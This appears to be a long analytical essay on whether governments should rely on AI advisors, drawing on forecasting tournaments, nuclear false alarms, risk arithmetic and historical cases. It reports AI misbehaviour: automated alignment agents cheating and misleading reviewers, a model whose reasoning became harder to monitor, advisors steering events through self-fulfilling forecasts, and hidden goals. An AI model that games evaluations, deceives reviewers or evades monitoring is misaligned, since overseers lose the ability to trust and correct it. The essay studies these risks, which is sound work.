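The AI systems' success may also depend partly on people. Cassi's April entry adjusted its forecasts to those of the crowd, and the Google entry just behind it had access to the crowd's forecast. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes superforecasters rightly holding steady on a question about the US Federal Reserve, and argues that an AI system anchored to markets must move whenever the markets do. If people stopped forecasting because AI did it just as well, such a system would lose one of its sources.

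The forecasting site Metaculus avoids some of these problems by giving humans and AI systems the same questions and hiding the humans' forecasts from the AI systems. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports scores on a scale where zero would mean the teams did equally well.

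| Tournament | Bot team's score | Did the professionals clearly win? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In about a year, the bots went from their worst result to nearly matching the humans. According to Metaculus, in the spring the bots were behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions but ahead on numerical ones, though the samples were small. In the summer, the four best individual forecasters were still human. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so a government that bought an average AI forecaster would get much worse forecasts than it would expect from the headline results.

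On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. Hundreds of people and bots had competed to forecast things like the price of oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. Hindustan Times reports that the winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. But the questions covered only four months, and the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future describes such wins as more like exhibition results than the results of strict contests.

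The optimists' comparison therefore favours AI on short-range questions about public events, where it is about as accurate as the best human forecasters and far cheaper. Governments have begun to act on this. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, a new forecasting company, has already worked for the British government.

But a forecast is only part of advice. A health minister needs to know whether closing the airports would reduce deaths. She can't learn this from a forecast of deaths if the airports close, because governments close airports when an outbreak looks bad, so closures may be associated with more deaths even if they save lives. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on "if this, then what" questions in about late 2025, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones.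 Experts there thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters but expect gradual improvement.

The institute is now testing cause and effect in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. Nobody can replay history this way, so human advisors have never proved themselves on questions of cause and effect either. They also haven't proved themselves on forecasts over many years. Yann Riviere, who forecasts for Mantic, thinks people are still better than AI at these long-range forecasts, but competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly.

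### People advised by AI

Most governments would keep their experts and give them AI tools, so the realistic alternative to human experts alone is human experts using AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but it tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A likely reason is that people who know more than an AI system can tell when to ignore it, while people who know less overrule it when it is right.

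Most of those experiments used AI systems far weaker than today's, so they don't show what current AI can do. But the pattern has reappeared with newer models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for doctors with only their usual reference works. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

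In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), by Philipp Schoenegger, Tetlock and others, 991 people made forecasts with the help of an AI assistant. Those given a GPT-4 assistant with instructions on good forecasting were roughly a quarter more accurate than those given a weaker chatbot that offered no forecasts. However, an assistant that the researchers had told to be overconfident and to ignore past frequencies helped about as much. This could mean that people take what is useful from a flawed advisor, or that they don't notice the flaws. Only the first would be good news for a government with an imperfect advisor, and the improvement in accuracy alone doesn't show which is true.

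Expert institutions also do things that forecasting scores don't measure. Forethought wants AI to provide scenario planning on demand. A commenter on its *AI tools for strategic awareness* with experience of such exercises replied that much of their value comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future. If a computer supplied four options, officials might never consider a fifth that only they had the background to see.

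None of this research measures how often people stop a disastrous recommendation. Suppose a doctor overrules an AI system ten times and is wrong nine times. She lowers the pair's average accuracy, so she would look like a burden in an experiment. But if each of the nine mistakes caused a patient a week of discomfort and the tenth decision saved a life, the patients are better off with her involved.

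### Three nuclear false alarms

Several times during the Cold War, people had to decide whether a machine's warning of a nuclear attack was real. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile launch. Data simulating an attack had got into the live warning system. Fighter planes took off, but officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

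On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip made displays at American command posts show constantly changing numbers of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers saw that the displays at different posts disagreed and that the sensors had detected nothing. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real first strike would involve far more than five and reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered it. Petrov later said he had thought the odds that the attack was real were about even.

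These cases are some of the best evidence for keeping people in charge of decisions about survival. In the first two, officers could check the warning against other evidence, and Petrov had an idea, independent of the satellites, of what a real attack would look like. A committee that knew only what the warning computer displayed would have had much less reason to doubt it.

But the fact that people caught three false alarms is weak evidence that they are reliable. A human check that stopped only 80 per cent of serious false alarms would still stop three in a row about half the time. The record is also biased, because a false alarm that led to nuclear war might have left nobody to study it. People were also partly to blame, since somebody had let simulated data reach a live system.

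The warning systems of 1979 to 1983 were also very different from a modern AI advisor, which could compare satellite and radar data and might take into account that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. An optimist can reasonably say that such an advisor would have dismissed all three alarms sooner than the officers did. But it might also make a rarer kind of mistake, one that it explained persuasively and that no officer had the evidence to dispute.

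### Why average accuracy cannot settle the comparison

Forecasting tournaments barely penalize errors about rare disasters. On a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. If a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening this year, calling it impossible worsens the score by 0.0001 on average. Saying 75 per cent when the true chance is 80 per cent worsens it by 0.0025, 25 times as much. A developer who wants to climb a leaderboard therefore has more to gain from working on ordinary questions, even if a government would much rather be warned of a disaster.

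A forecaster who is wrong less often may still make larger errors. In the spring tournament, the professionals beat the bots on 64 per cent of the questions, but Metaculus found that the two teams nearly tied overall because the bots won many of their questions by larger margins. Forecasters who err almost equally often can differ greatly in how badly they err, and for existential risk the size of the worst errors matters most.

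An advisor can be much more accurate than another without being safer, as a hypothetical example shows. A country makes 1,000 important security decisions in a century. Human experts would give bad advice on 100 of them, and an AI advisor on only 20. Most of these errors would be harmless or expensive, but a few would cause an existential catastrophe unless somebody corrected them in time.

| | Human experts | AI advisor that people rarely question | AI advisor with fewer dangerous errors and better checks |
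|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 decisions | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of errors that are dangerous | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Share of dangerous errors caught | 95% | 60% | 95% |
| Chance of catastrophe per century | 0.5% | 4% | 0.1% |

The AI advisor in the middle column makes a fifth as many errors as the experts but is eight times as likely to bring about a catastrophe. A larger share of its errors are dangerous, perhaps because it fails mainly in unfamiliar situations. People also catch a smaller share of them, because an advisor that is right 98 per cent of the time gives them little reason to check. The advisor in the last column is equally accurate but a fifth as likely as the experts to bring about a catastrophe. Counting errors would not distinguish the two AI advisors, although one is forty times as dangerous as the other.

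The risk also depends on whether advisors make the same errors. Three governments might each be watching for an engineered virus that any one of them could contain if it noticed in time. If each government's experts miss 10 per cent of such outbreaks, independently of the others, all three miss the same outbreak only 0.1 per cent of the time. If the governments instead share an AI advisor that misses 1 per cent, all three miss that 1 per cent. The chance that nobody contains an outbreak is then ten times higher, even though each government misses only a tenth as many as before.

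For other dangers, sharing the advisor helps. Suppose the same three governments face a false alarm of nuclear attack, and a catastrophe follows if even one of them believes it. If each government relies on its own experts, who have a 10 per cent chance of being fooled, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one government will be fooled. If all three rely on the shared advisor, which is fooled 1 per cent of the time, the chance is 1 per cent. Separate judgements increase the risk here because one wrong answer is enough to cause a disaster, whereas they reduce it when one correct answer is enough to prevent one.

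The virus example overstates the reliability of human institutions because it assumes that their errors are independent. Governments read the same journals and hire from the same universities, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows how a whole profession can underestimate the same thing. If all three groups of experts missed even 1 per cent of outbreaks for a shared reason, relying on them would be no safer than relying on the AI advisor.

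The optimist is right to compare AI advisors with human institutions, but neither side has the figures needed on dangerous errors that nobody catches. The tournaments measure AI forecasters' accuracy over a few months. The false alarms show that people have sometimes caught a machine's worst mistakes when they had other evidence and were willing to doubt the machine. A government that adopts an AI advisor for its accuracy can still keep other sources of evidence and people willing to doubt the advisor, but it has to pay for sensors and staff that will seem unnecessary in nearly every year.

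## Whether one concentrated risk is easier to manage than many

Money that a civilization spends on backup sensors and trained staff is unavailable for other protections. If relying on AI advisors concentrates most of the risk in one source, people can focus most of their effort on that source. This could be a reason to welcome concentrated risk, even if the total risk were no lower at first.

Suppose ten unrelated hazards each carry a 1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe per century, and each unit of effort, perhaps a decade of work by a large institute, halves the risk from any one of them. A civilization with ten units does best to put one into each hazard, which reduces the total risk to about 5 per cent. Now suppose an AI advisor removes all ten hazards but introduces a new one with a 10 per cent risk. The civilization can use all ten units to halve that risk ten times, to about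 0.01 per cent. Reducing the ten original hazards to the same total would take 100 units.

AI systems also have features that could make the same effort reduce more risk. Developers can deliver a fix to every user, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, faster than any government could correct a bad habit in all its hospitals. Repeated tests are also easier to run on an AI system than on officials, who remember an inspection and behave accordingly. Developers can ask the system the same question ten thousand times, then change one word and ask again, with no memory of earlier trials to affect the answers.

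### When extra effort achieves less

The first few units of effort may deal with the easy problems and leave the hard ones. This table shows the risk remaining after ten units under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Ten hazards of 1% | One hazard of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit halves a hazard | 5% | 0.01% |
| The first unit removes half of a hazard, the second a third of the rest, the third a quarter, and so on | 5% | 0.9% |
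| Half of every hazard never responds to effort | 7.5% | 5% |
| The single hazard has four separate causes of 2.5% each | 5% | 1.9% |
| Every unit removes half a percentage point | 5% | 5% |
| The single hazard does not fall until people have spent twenty units | 5% | 10% |

Concentrating the risk is still better in the first four rows, but by much less when returns diminish. The advantage disappears if each unit of effort removes a fixed amount of risk, because a large hazard then shrinks no faster than a small one. In the last row, concentrating the risk is a mistake, because all the effort goes into a problem too hard to solve with the resources available. If the chance that the problem is too hard is about one half, and each unit of effort otherwise halves the hazard, concentrating the risk and spreading it leave the same risk on average.

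The row with four causes may describe AI advisors most accurately. Incompetence, dishonesty, misalignment and capture need different remedies, so they remain separate problems even when grouped as "advisor hazard". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns that blocking one route to catastrophe does not settle the overall risk, because other routes and shared weaknesses may remain. The example also assumes that the advisor removes all ten original hazards. If good advice leaves a residual hazard of 2 per cent, people will have to manage that as well as the risks from the advisor.

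### Is an advisor easier to make safe than an agent?

One reason the advisor hazard may be manageable is that an advisor need not act. An oracle AI only answers questions, unlike an agent, which acts on the world to achieve goals. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways to control an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

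In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system of this kind called Scientist AI. They argue that an AI system must have intelligence, goals, and ways of acting on the world to be a dangerous agent, and that removing any one of these should prevent most ways people could lose control. Scientist AI would have no goals and could only report probabilities.

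Scientist AI has two parts. The first generates theories to explain the data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. The second answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions according to those weights. Suppose two theories about a live vaccine have equal weight. Under one, the vaccine is harmless, and under the other, it has a 40 per cent chance of starting an epidemic. A system that used only the first theory would report no danger, but Scientist AI would average the two and report a 20 per cent risk.

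Each properly posed question has only one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system could not slant its answers. Real training only approximates this, though Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the system closer. They also think hidden agendas are unlikely because simpler theories start with more weight. Each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its initial weight, so a theory that needs ten more bits to include a secret goal starts with about a thousandth of the weight it would have without one.

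But advice also changes events, because people act on it. Suppose a government asks its advisor whether a neighbour will attack. If the advisor says an attack is likely, the government mobilizes, and the alarmed neighbour strikes first. If the advisor says an attack is unlikely, neither army moves. Either forecast would come true, so requiring accuracy doesn't determine which one the advisor should give. An advisor that preferred war could bring it about without making a false prediction.

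Bengio and colleagues recognize this problem. They suggest asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer, and using a second copy to judge whether releasing the answer would do harm. The system would also keep no memory between questions, which would make it harder for the system to pursue a plan over several answers.

These precautions help with forecasts more than with recommendations. The government also needs to know what will happen if it mobilizes, and what to do instead. Bengio and colleagues accept that some dangers of AI agents could return when people ask for plans. A user could even turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking how to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. A cabinet that follows every recommendation within the hour would be using the system in much the same way.

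Limiting an AI system to advice therefore removes more of the hazard when people are willing and able to refuse it. It does less to prevent capture, since an owner could still misuse an oracle or convert it into an agent. Scientist AI is a research plan, and Bengio and colleagues say that researchers have tried its methods for generating theories only in narrow fields with short theories. The leading AI companies are focusing on agents, so governments may end up taking advice from systems that can also act.

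### AI systems that repair AI systems

If AI systems could do alignment research, the amount that could be done would no longer depend on the number of human researchers. Forethought suggests that automation could turn alignment from a practically impossible problem into one that can be solved with enough computing power.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and concealed uncertainty. Their automated researchers were agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic employs one of the three authors and runs the fellowship programme that another belongs to.

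Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, write it up and train a small language model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model on three to five tests of the fault. The agents could read one another's results and build on the best methods, but they never saw the test questions. The experimenters also hid one test from the agents entirely.

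On all ten faults, the agents' leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. Their methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, when agents tried to improve the score on just one test, the improvement did not carry over to others, so an effort concentrated on one hazard still needs several ways of measuring it.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the researchers addressed, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so the same budget covers many more attempts by agents.

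Another trial came closer to the problem of supervising a more capable advisor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. That early version had already received some alignment training. After about 60 hours, it scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The result is encouraging, but Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were close in ability, and the audit covered only the same ten faults.

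Chen and colleagues found that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by luck, but in eight an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods that the paper reports as successes came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that an AI researcher more determined to earn high scores might tamper with the tests or choose only its best runs.

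The larger limitation is that an agent can reduce a fault only if somebody knows about it and can measure it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute concentrate on what nobody can measure directly. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI systems helps to establish that the next is safe, and argue that the plan could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments even if no AI system tries to sabotage it.

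Researchers cannot safely put a possibly misaligned system in charge of something vital to see what it does, so they have to rely on substitutes such as honesty tests. People often misjudge what the results imply, so training AI systems to do this research can reward convincing mistakes. The systems also make mistakes that reviewers may not think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. In most sciences, later experiments expose errors like these, but here the first clear evidence might be a catastrophe.

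A safety assessment can be wrong even if every result in it is correct. Suppose an advisor has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned, and it passes three tests. An aligned advisor always passes each test, and a misaligned one passes each test 20 per cent of the time. If the tests fail independently, the chance that the advisor is misaligned falls below 0.1 per cent. If a misaligned advisor that passes one test always passes the others, the chance is about 2.2 per cent. Researchers who wrongly assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 25. Bowkis and colleagues expect this mistake to become more likely when AI systems with the same training produce most of the evidence.

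The two papers are compatible, since Chen and colleagues chose measurable faults partly because of this concern. Automated research may quickly reduce the measurable part of the advisor hazard and leave the rest almost unchanged. That would resemble the table row where half of the hazard stays the same regardless of effort, except that nobody would know how large the remaining part was.

### Reading an advisor's reasoning

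Developers use other programs to monitor the written reasoning of AI systems for signs of misbehaviour. This would make AI advisors considerably easier to monitor than ministry officials, who don't produce a record of their thoughts. But this advantage depends on how informative the written reasoning is, and developers can lose it when they change a model's design or training.

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to the company's safety documentation, quoted by Gizmodo, there was "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use the model's written reasoning, compared with previous models. The finding is awkward for OpenAI because several of its researchers had put their names to a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but fragile.

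OpenAI says the evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. A model can therefore behave better on average while becoming harder to inspect. That may be a bad tradeoff for an advisor whose rare failures matter most, because developers would be less likely to notice a dangerous tendency before it caused harm.

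According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending its design until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organization, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Such a standard would matter more if one advisor were dominant, because a single design decision could make the advice everyone receives harder to inspect.

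### One target and one fault

A shared advisor is also a more valuable target. Suppose ten governments use ten different advisors, and secret control of each is worth £1 billion to a hostile state. If all ten switch to the same advisor, control of it might be worth £10 billion, so the hostile state has reason to spend up to ten times as much on breaking in. But the governments can also pool their security budgets. Whether they end up safer depends on whether extra money helps the defender or the attacker more, and the attacker has to succeed only once.

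Developers can copy a fault as easily as a repair. They can reduce this danger by giving an update to a few users first, which works well for frequent faults but can miss rare ones. Suppose an update causes a serious error once in 100,000 consultations. A trial of 10,000 consultations has only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. If the developers then release the update to everyone, ten million consultations would produce about 100 serious errors.

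### Can safety measures make the eventual failure worse?

Some philosophers argue that making AI safer could be dangerous. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Giving it to her would be wrong, because she would climb higher before falling and might die instead of breaking a few bones. The corresponding argument about AI has four premises.

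1. A serious AI safety failure will happen.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not adopt safety measures for AI. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask supporters of AI safety which premise they reject. The argument fits concentrated advice well if the height of the climb represents how much people entrust to the advisor, because each improvement in safety gives them a reason to entrust it with more.

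Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than danger grows. As the arithmetic of replacing advisors showed, failure need not become certain if the risk keeps halving. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can become. They add that perfect safety requires ever greater precision, while causing damage requires none. They also argue that if AI strengthens protection and danger equally, danger will sometimes get ahead by chance.

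If these limits keep the hazard above some fixed level, failure is certain eventually, but it might take a million years. But the argument can hold even if failure isn't certain. Suppose an advisor without safety measures would soon fail and kill 10,000 people. With safety measures, it has a 99 per cent chance of never failing and a 1 per cent chance of failing after the whole world has come to rely on it, killing a billion. The safety measures raise the expected number of deaths from 10,000 to 10 million.

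The second premise is weaker when the danger is already existential. Cappelen and colleagues grant in a footnote that if there is a limit to how bad things can get, their argument applies only until the climber reaches a height that might kill her. If she is already 200 feet up, chalk helps her live longer without making a fall more deadly. A civilization with nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens may already be in the same position, which is why it might want an AI advisor. Cappelen and colleagues could reply that some outcomes are worse than extinction, such as an AI system that enslaves and tortures people forever.

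One could also resist the second premise by arguing that people can limit the damage when an AI system fails. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this would work with a very powerful system, and they worry that protection against failure would encourage faster development. But they compare the problem to a climber who might fall, and they allow that it could be a great idea to fix handles to the rock, which would help her climb and give her something to grab if she fell. A government that uses an AI advisor but keeps its own sensors and trained staff has something like those handles.

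Other critics, whom Cappelen and colleagues call holists, object that the argument counts only the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and the police can save only the village. They should obviously save it, even though the first successful attack will then be larger. Cappelen and colleagues treat holism as a challenge to the third premise, but this example seems to count against the second, since the rescue makes the first disaster worse and the overall outcome better. Cappelen and colleagues reply that nobody knows whether later AI disasters are inevitable, and that a small early one might prevent a larger one. That is possible, but only if people learn the right lesson from the small disaster.

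Holists also point to the benefits of AI. Cappelen and colleagues accept that safer aircraft may have led to larger aircraft and deadlier crashes, and that air travel is still worth it. They doubt anyone can be as confident that powerful AI is worth it, because its long-term effects are much harder to predict. But the case for an AI advisor depends on the other catastrophes it prevents. If the advisor in the earlier example also reduced the chance of a pandemic that would kill a billion people by 2 percentage points, it would save 20 million lives on average, twice the expected deaths from its own failure.

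The third premise deserves the most attention from anyone who builds or buys AI advisors, because it depends on how people respond to safety improvements. If an improvement halves the chance of failure but leads people to entrust the advisor with three times as much, the expected harm rises by half. A thousandfold improvement, like the fall from 10 to 0.01 per cent, is much harder to offset, especially if nearly everyone already relies on the advisor. The argument is therefore strongest against small safety improvements that lead people to rely on an advisor much more. A government can avoid that result by improving its advisor without giving it new responsibilities each time.

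## Historical cases of reliance on one source of advice

Governments relied on advice they could not check long before AI existed. Four well-known cases ended badly: the Greek oracle at Delphi, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko in the Soviet Union, the American credit-rating agencies before 2008, and the 2002 American estimate of Iraq's weapons. Useful questions about each case are who relied on the source and why, how it failed, who could have checked it, and how the error came to light.

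### The oracle at Delphi

Greek cities consulted the oracle at Delphi about wars, laws and new colonies. A priestess, the Pythia, gave answers that people believed came from the god Apollo. In the late sixth century BC, the sons of the tyrant Peisistratus ruled Athens, and a rich family called the Alcmaeonids was in exile. In his *Histories*, the historian Herodotus repeats an Athenian story that the family bribed the Pythia to tell every Spartan who came, on public or private business, to free Athens. The Spartans sent an army against the tyrants, even though they were close friends, because they put the god's will above human ties.

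Nobody could ask Apollo whether the Pythia had reported him correctly, but the Spartans did have a clue, because they got the same command whatever they asked. They seem to have taken the repetition as a sign that the god was serious. When Grok behaved in a similarly odd way, its users recognized within hours that this was a sign of tampering.

The Spartans eventually learned of the plot. According to Herodotus, they were angry that they had driven out their friends and that the Athenians showed no gratitude. Yet about fifteen years later they asked Delphi whether Demaratus, one of their two kings, was the son of the previous king, Ariston. The other king, Cleomenes, wanted to get rid of Demaratus, so he won over Cobon, an influential Delphian, who persuaded the priestess to say that Demaratus was not Ariston's son. This plot also came to light, and Herodotus reports that Cobon went into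 exile and the priestess lost her position.

The Spartans may have gone back to the oracle because they blamed only the people who had corrupted it. They may also have had no other authority that both sides of a quarrel over the throne would accept. Replacing the priestess did not change that, so there was just as much reason to bribe the next one.

The evidence for all this is thin. Herodotus wrote decades after the events and credits the first story to the Athenians. The Spartans may have had their own reasons to attack Athens, and the story of a bribed priestess would have been a convenient excuse once they regretted it.

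### Lysenko and Soviet biology

In the late 1920s, Stalin forced Soviet peasants onto collective farms, which led to hunger and a demand for quick scientific remedies. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) describes how Lysenko responded by proposing to chill the seeds of winter crops and sow them in spring, which he claimed would greatly increase yields. In 1929, several leading plant scientists called the technique promising but advised thorough testing first. The authorities ordered its immediate use in 1931.

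Lysenko kept Soviet officials' trust by promising more than his rivals. Geneticists said they needed four or five years to breed new crop varieties, and he said he could do it in two or three. His peasant background also helped, because the state wanted to replace the old educated class. Like Stalin, he believed that plants pass on traits they acquire during their lives. The famine of 1932–33, which killed about six million people, strengthened his position because it made officials even more desperate for results.

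By 1935 it was clear that chilling seeds took too much labour and could stop them germinating. Lysenko blamed these failures on enemies. Geneticists could check his claims, and many said he was wrong, but he answered with political accusations. Between 1936 and 1938 the state shot 12 of the 52 members of the agricultural academy on false charges. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading geneticist, had helped Lysenko early in his career. The state arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison.

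According to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Lysenkoism in Biology*, even Yuri Zhdanov, head of the Communist Party's science section, had to write a letter of repentance after he criticized Lysenko in 1948 and Lysenko complained to Stalin. Lysenko had promised Stalin a wheat that would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare, when ordinary wheat yielded 700 to 800. In August 1948, he presented his views to a meeting of the academy, where only 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics. Three of the eight recanted at once when Lysenko announced that the party leadership had approved his speech. Universities dismissed 127 teachers that autumn.

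Fear also made Lysenko's track record look better than it was. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, the breeder Pavel Luk'ianenko had used genetics to produce a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease. But he told the meeting that his work was based on Lysenko's school of biology, so Lysenko got credit for results from methods he was trying to ban. Goldman thought a track record might be the best evidence a novice can have about an expert, but Lysenko's would have misled anyone who didn't know how Luk'ianenko really worked.

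Specialists had known about the error all along, and it came to light once it became less dangerous to speak out. In 1955, two years after Stalin's death, more than 300 scientists, including the physicist Lev Landau, signed a letter demanding an end to Lysenko's dominance. Lysenko lost the presidency of the academy but went on advising the new leader, Nikita Khrushchev, until Khrushchev fell in 1964, 33 years after the order to sow chilled seed. Lysenko's followers continued to run agricultural colleges and train students for years afterwards.

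Borinskaya and colleagues call Lysenko "only Stalin's minion". If they are right, Stalin picked an advisor who agreed with him more than he was misled by one. A government could do the same with AI advisors, without arresting anyone, by choosing between them or having one retrained.

### Ratings written into law

A credit-rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay. From 1975, American regulators let brokers keep less capital in reserve against bonds with high ratings from recognized agencies. Later rules for banks, insurers and money-market funds used ratings in similar ways. Many investors relied on the agencies partly because the law required it and partly because the agencies had a long record of rating company debt.

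Before 2008, much of the agencies' business was rating securities made from mortgages. A bank would bundle thousands of home loans and sell slices of the bundle. Losses fell first on investors in the lowest slice and last on those in the top slice, so the top slice could seem very safe even when the loans were risky. Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of residential mortgage securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*.

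The safety of the top slice depends on whether borrowers default separately or together. Suppose a bundle contains 100 mortgages, each with a 10 per cent chance of default, and the top slice loses money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the top slice has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of losing money. Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that house prices fall everywhere. Each borrower has a 55 per cent chance of defaulting if prices fall and a 5 per cent chance otherwise. Each borrower's overall chance of default is still 10 per cent, but the top slice now has about a 10 per cent chance of losing money. The agencies badly underestimated how many borrowers would default at the same time.

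The rating agencies also had a motive not to examine the securities too closely. The banks that created the securities paid for the ratings, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. This gave each agency a reason to rate generously, although competition might otherwise have exposed a careless one. In a statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in 2010, Senator Carl Levin said that the three largest agencies had doubled their yearly revenue between 2002 and 2007, from under $3 billion to over $6 billion. Most of the increase came from rating complex products.

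Investors could have checked the ratings themselves, and a few read the details of the loans and bet against the securities. But checking took time, the rules allowed investors to rely on the rating alone, and a fund manager who refused to buy triple-A securities would have earned less than rivals while house prices kept rising.

The error became clear when borrowers defaulted. The New York Times (2008) followed one bundle of risky second mortgages that Goldman Sachs put together in 2006. Moody's and Standard & Poor's both rated its safest slice, worth $165 million, triple-A on 17 August 2006. Moody's cut the slice to its lowest investment grade a year later and to junk that December. This was typical, as Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

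Correcting the ratings also did great damage. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the 2011 report of a Senate subcommittee, describes how the two agencies downgraded hundreds of mortgage securities over a few days in July 2007. On one day in January 2008, Standard & Poor's downgraded more than 8,000 securities or put them under review. Investors sold the securities that had lost their investment grade, and the market for mortgage securities collapsed. The subcommittee called the sudden downgrades the immediate trigger of the crisis, "perhaps more than any other single event" (Insurance Journal, 2011). The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission said the trigger was the collapse of the housing bubble, fed by cheap credit and weak regulation. The two accounts are compatible, because falling house prices made the loans bad and the downgrades made everyone react at once.

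If every government relied on the same AI advisor, announcing that its advice from the last five years was unsound could be dangerous for the same reason. It would still be better to know, but thousands of institutions would have to change course in the same week with nothing else to guide them.

### A hundred reports from one man

In October 2002, the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Such an estimate is supposed to be the agencies' most authoritative assessment of a subject (Kerr, 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). The president, Congress and much of the public relied on it, and the United States invaded Iraq five months later. The WMD Commission, an official inquiry, concluded in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) that the agencies had been "dead wrong"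 in almost all their judgements about these weapons.

The estimate attributed its claim about mobile biological weapons factories to multiple sources, but one Iraqi émigré, code-named Curveball, had provided about 100 detailed reports, and two other informants had provided one each. Reports from another informant also went into the estimate, although defence intelligence officials had declared him a fabricator five months earlier. They had sent out a warning about him but never recalled his earlier reports. By Goldman's reasoning about copied opinions, Curveball's hundred reports counted for little more than one. But their number could give a reader a false impression of confirmation, and the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq notes that the president's daily briefings created the same impression.

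Analysts trusted Curveball because his reports were detailed, technically plausible and matched what they expected. After the 1991 Gulf War, they had found that Iraq's nuclear programme was far more advanced than they had thought, and they did not want to be fooled again. So they treated contrary evidence as a sign of concealment. When satellite pictures showed a wall across the path that Curveball's mobile factories supposedly used, analysts suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. Iraq had bought aluminium tubes identical in size and material to those in rockets it had declared in 1996. Most agencies thought the tubes were for enriching uranium and dismissed the rockets as a cover story.

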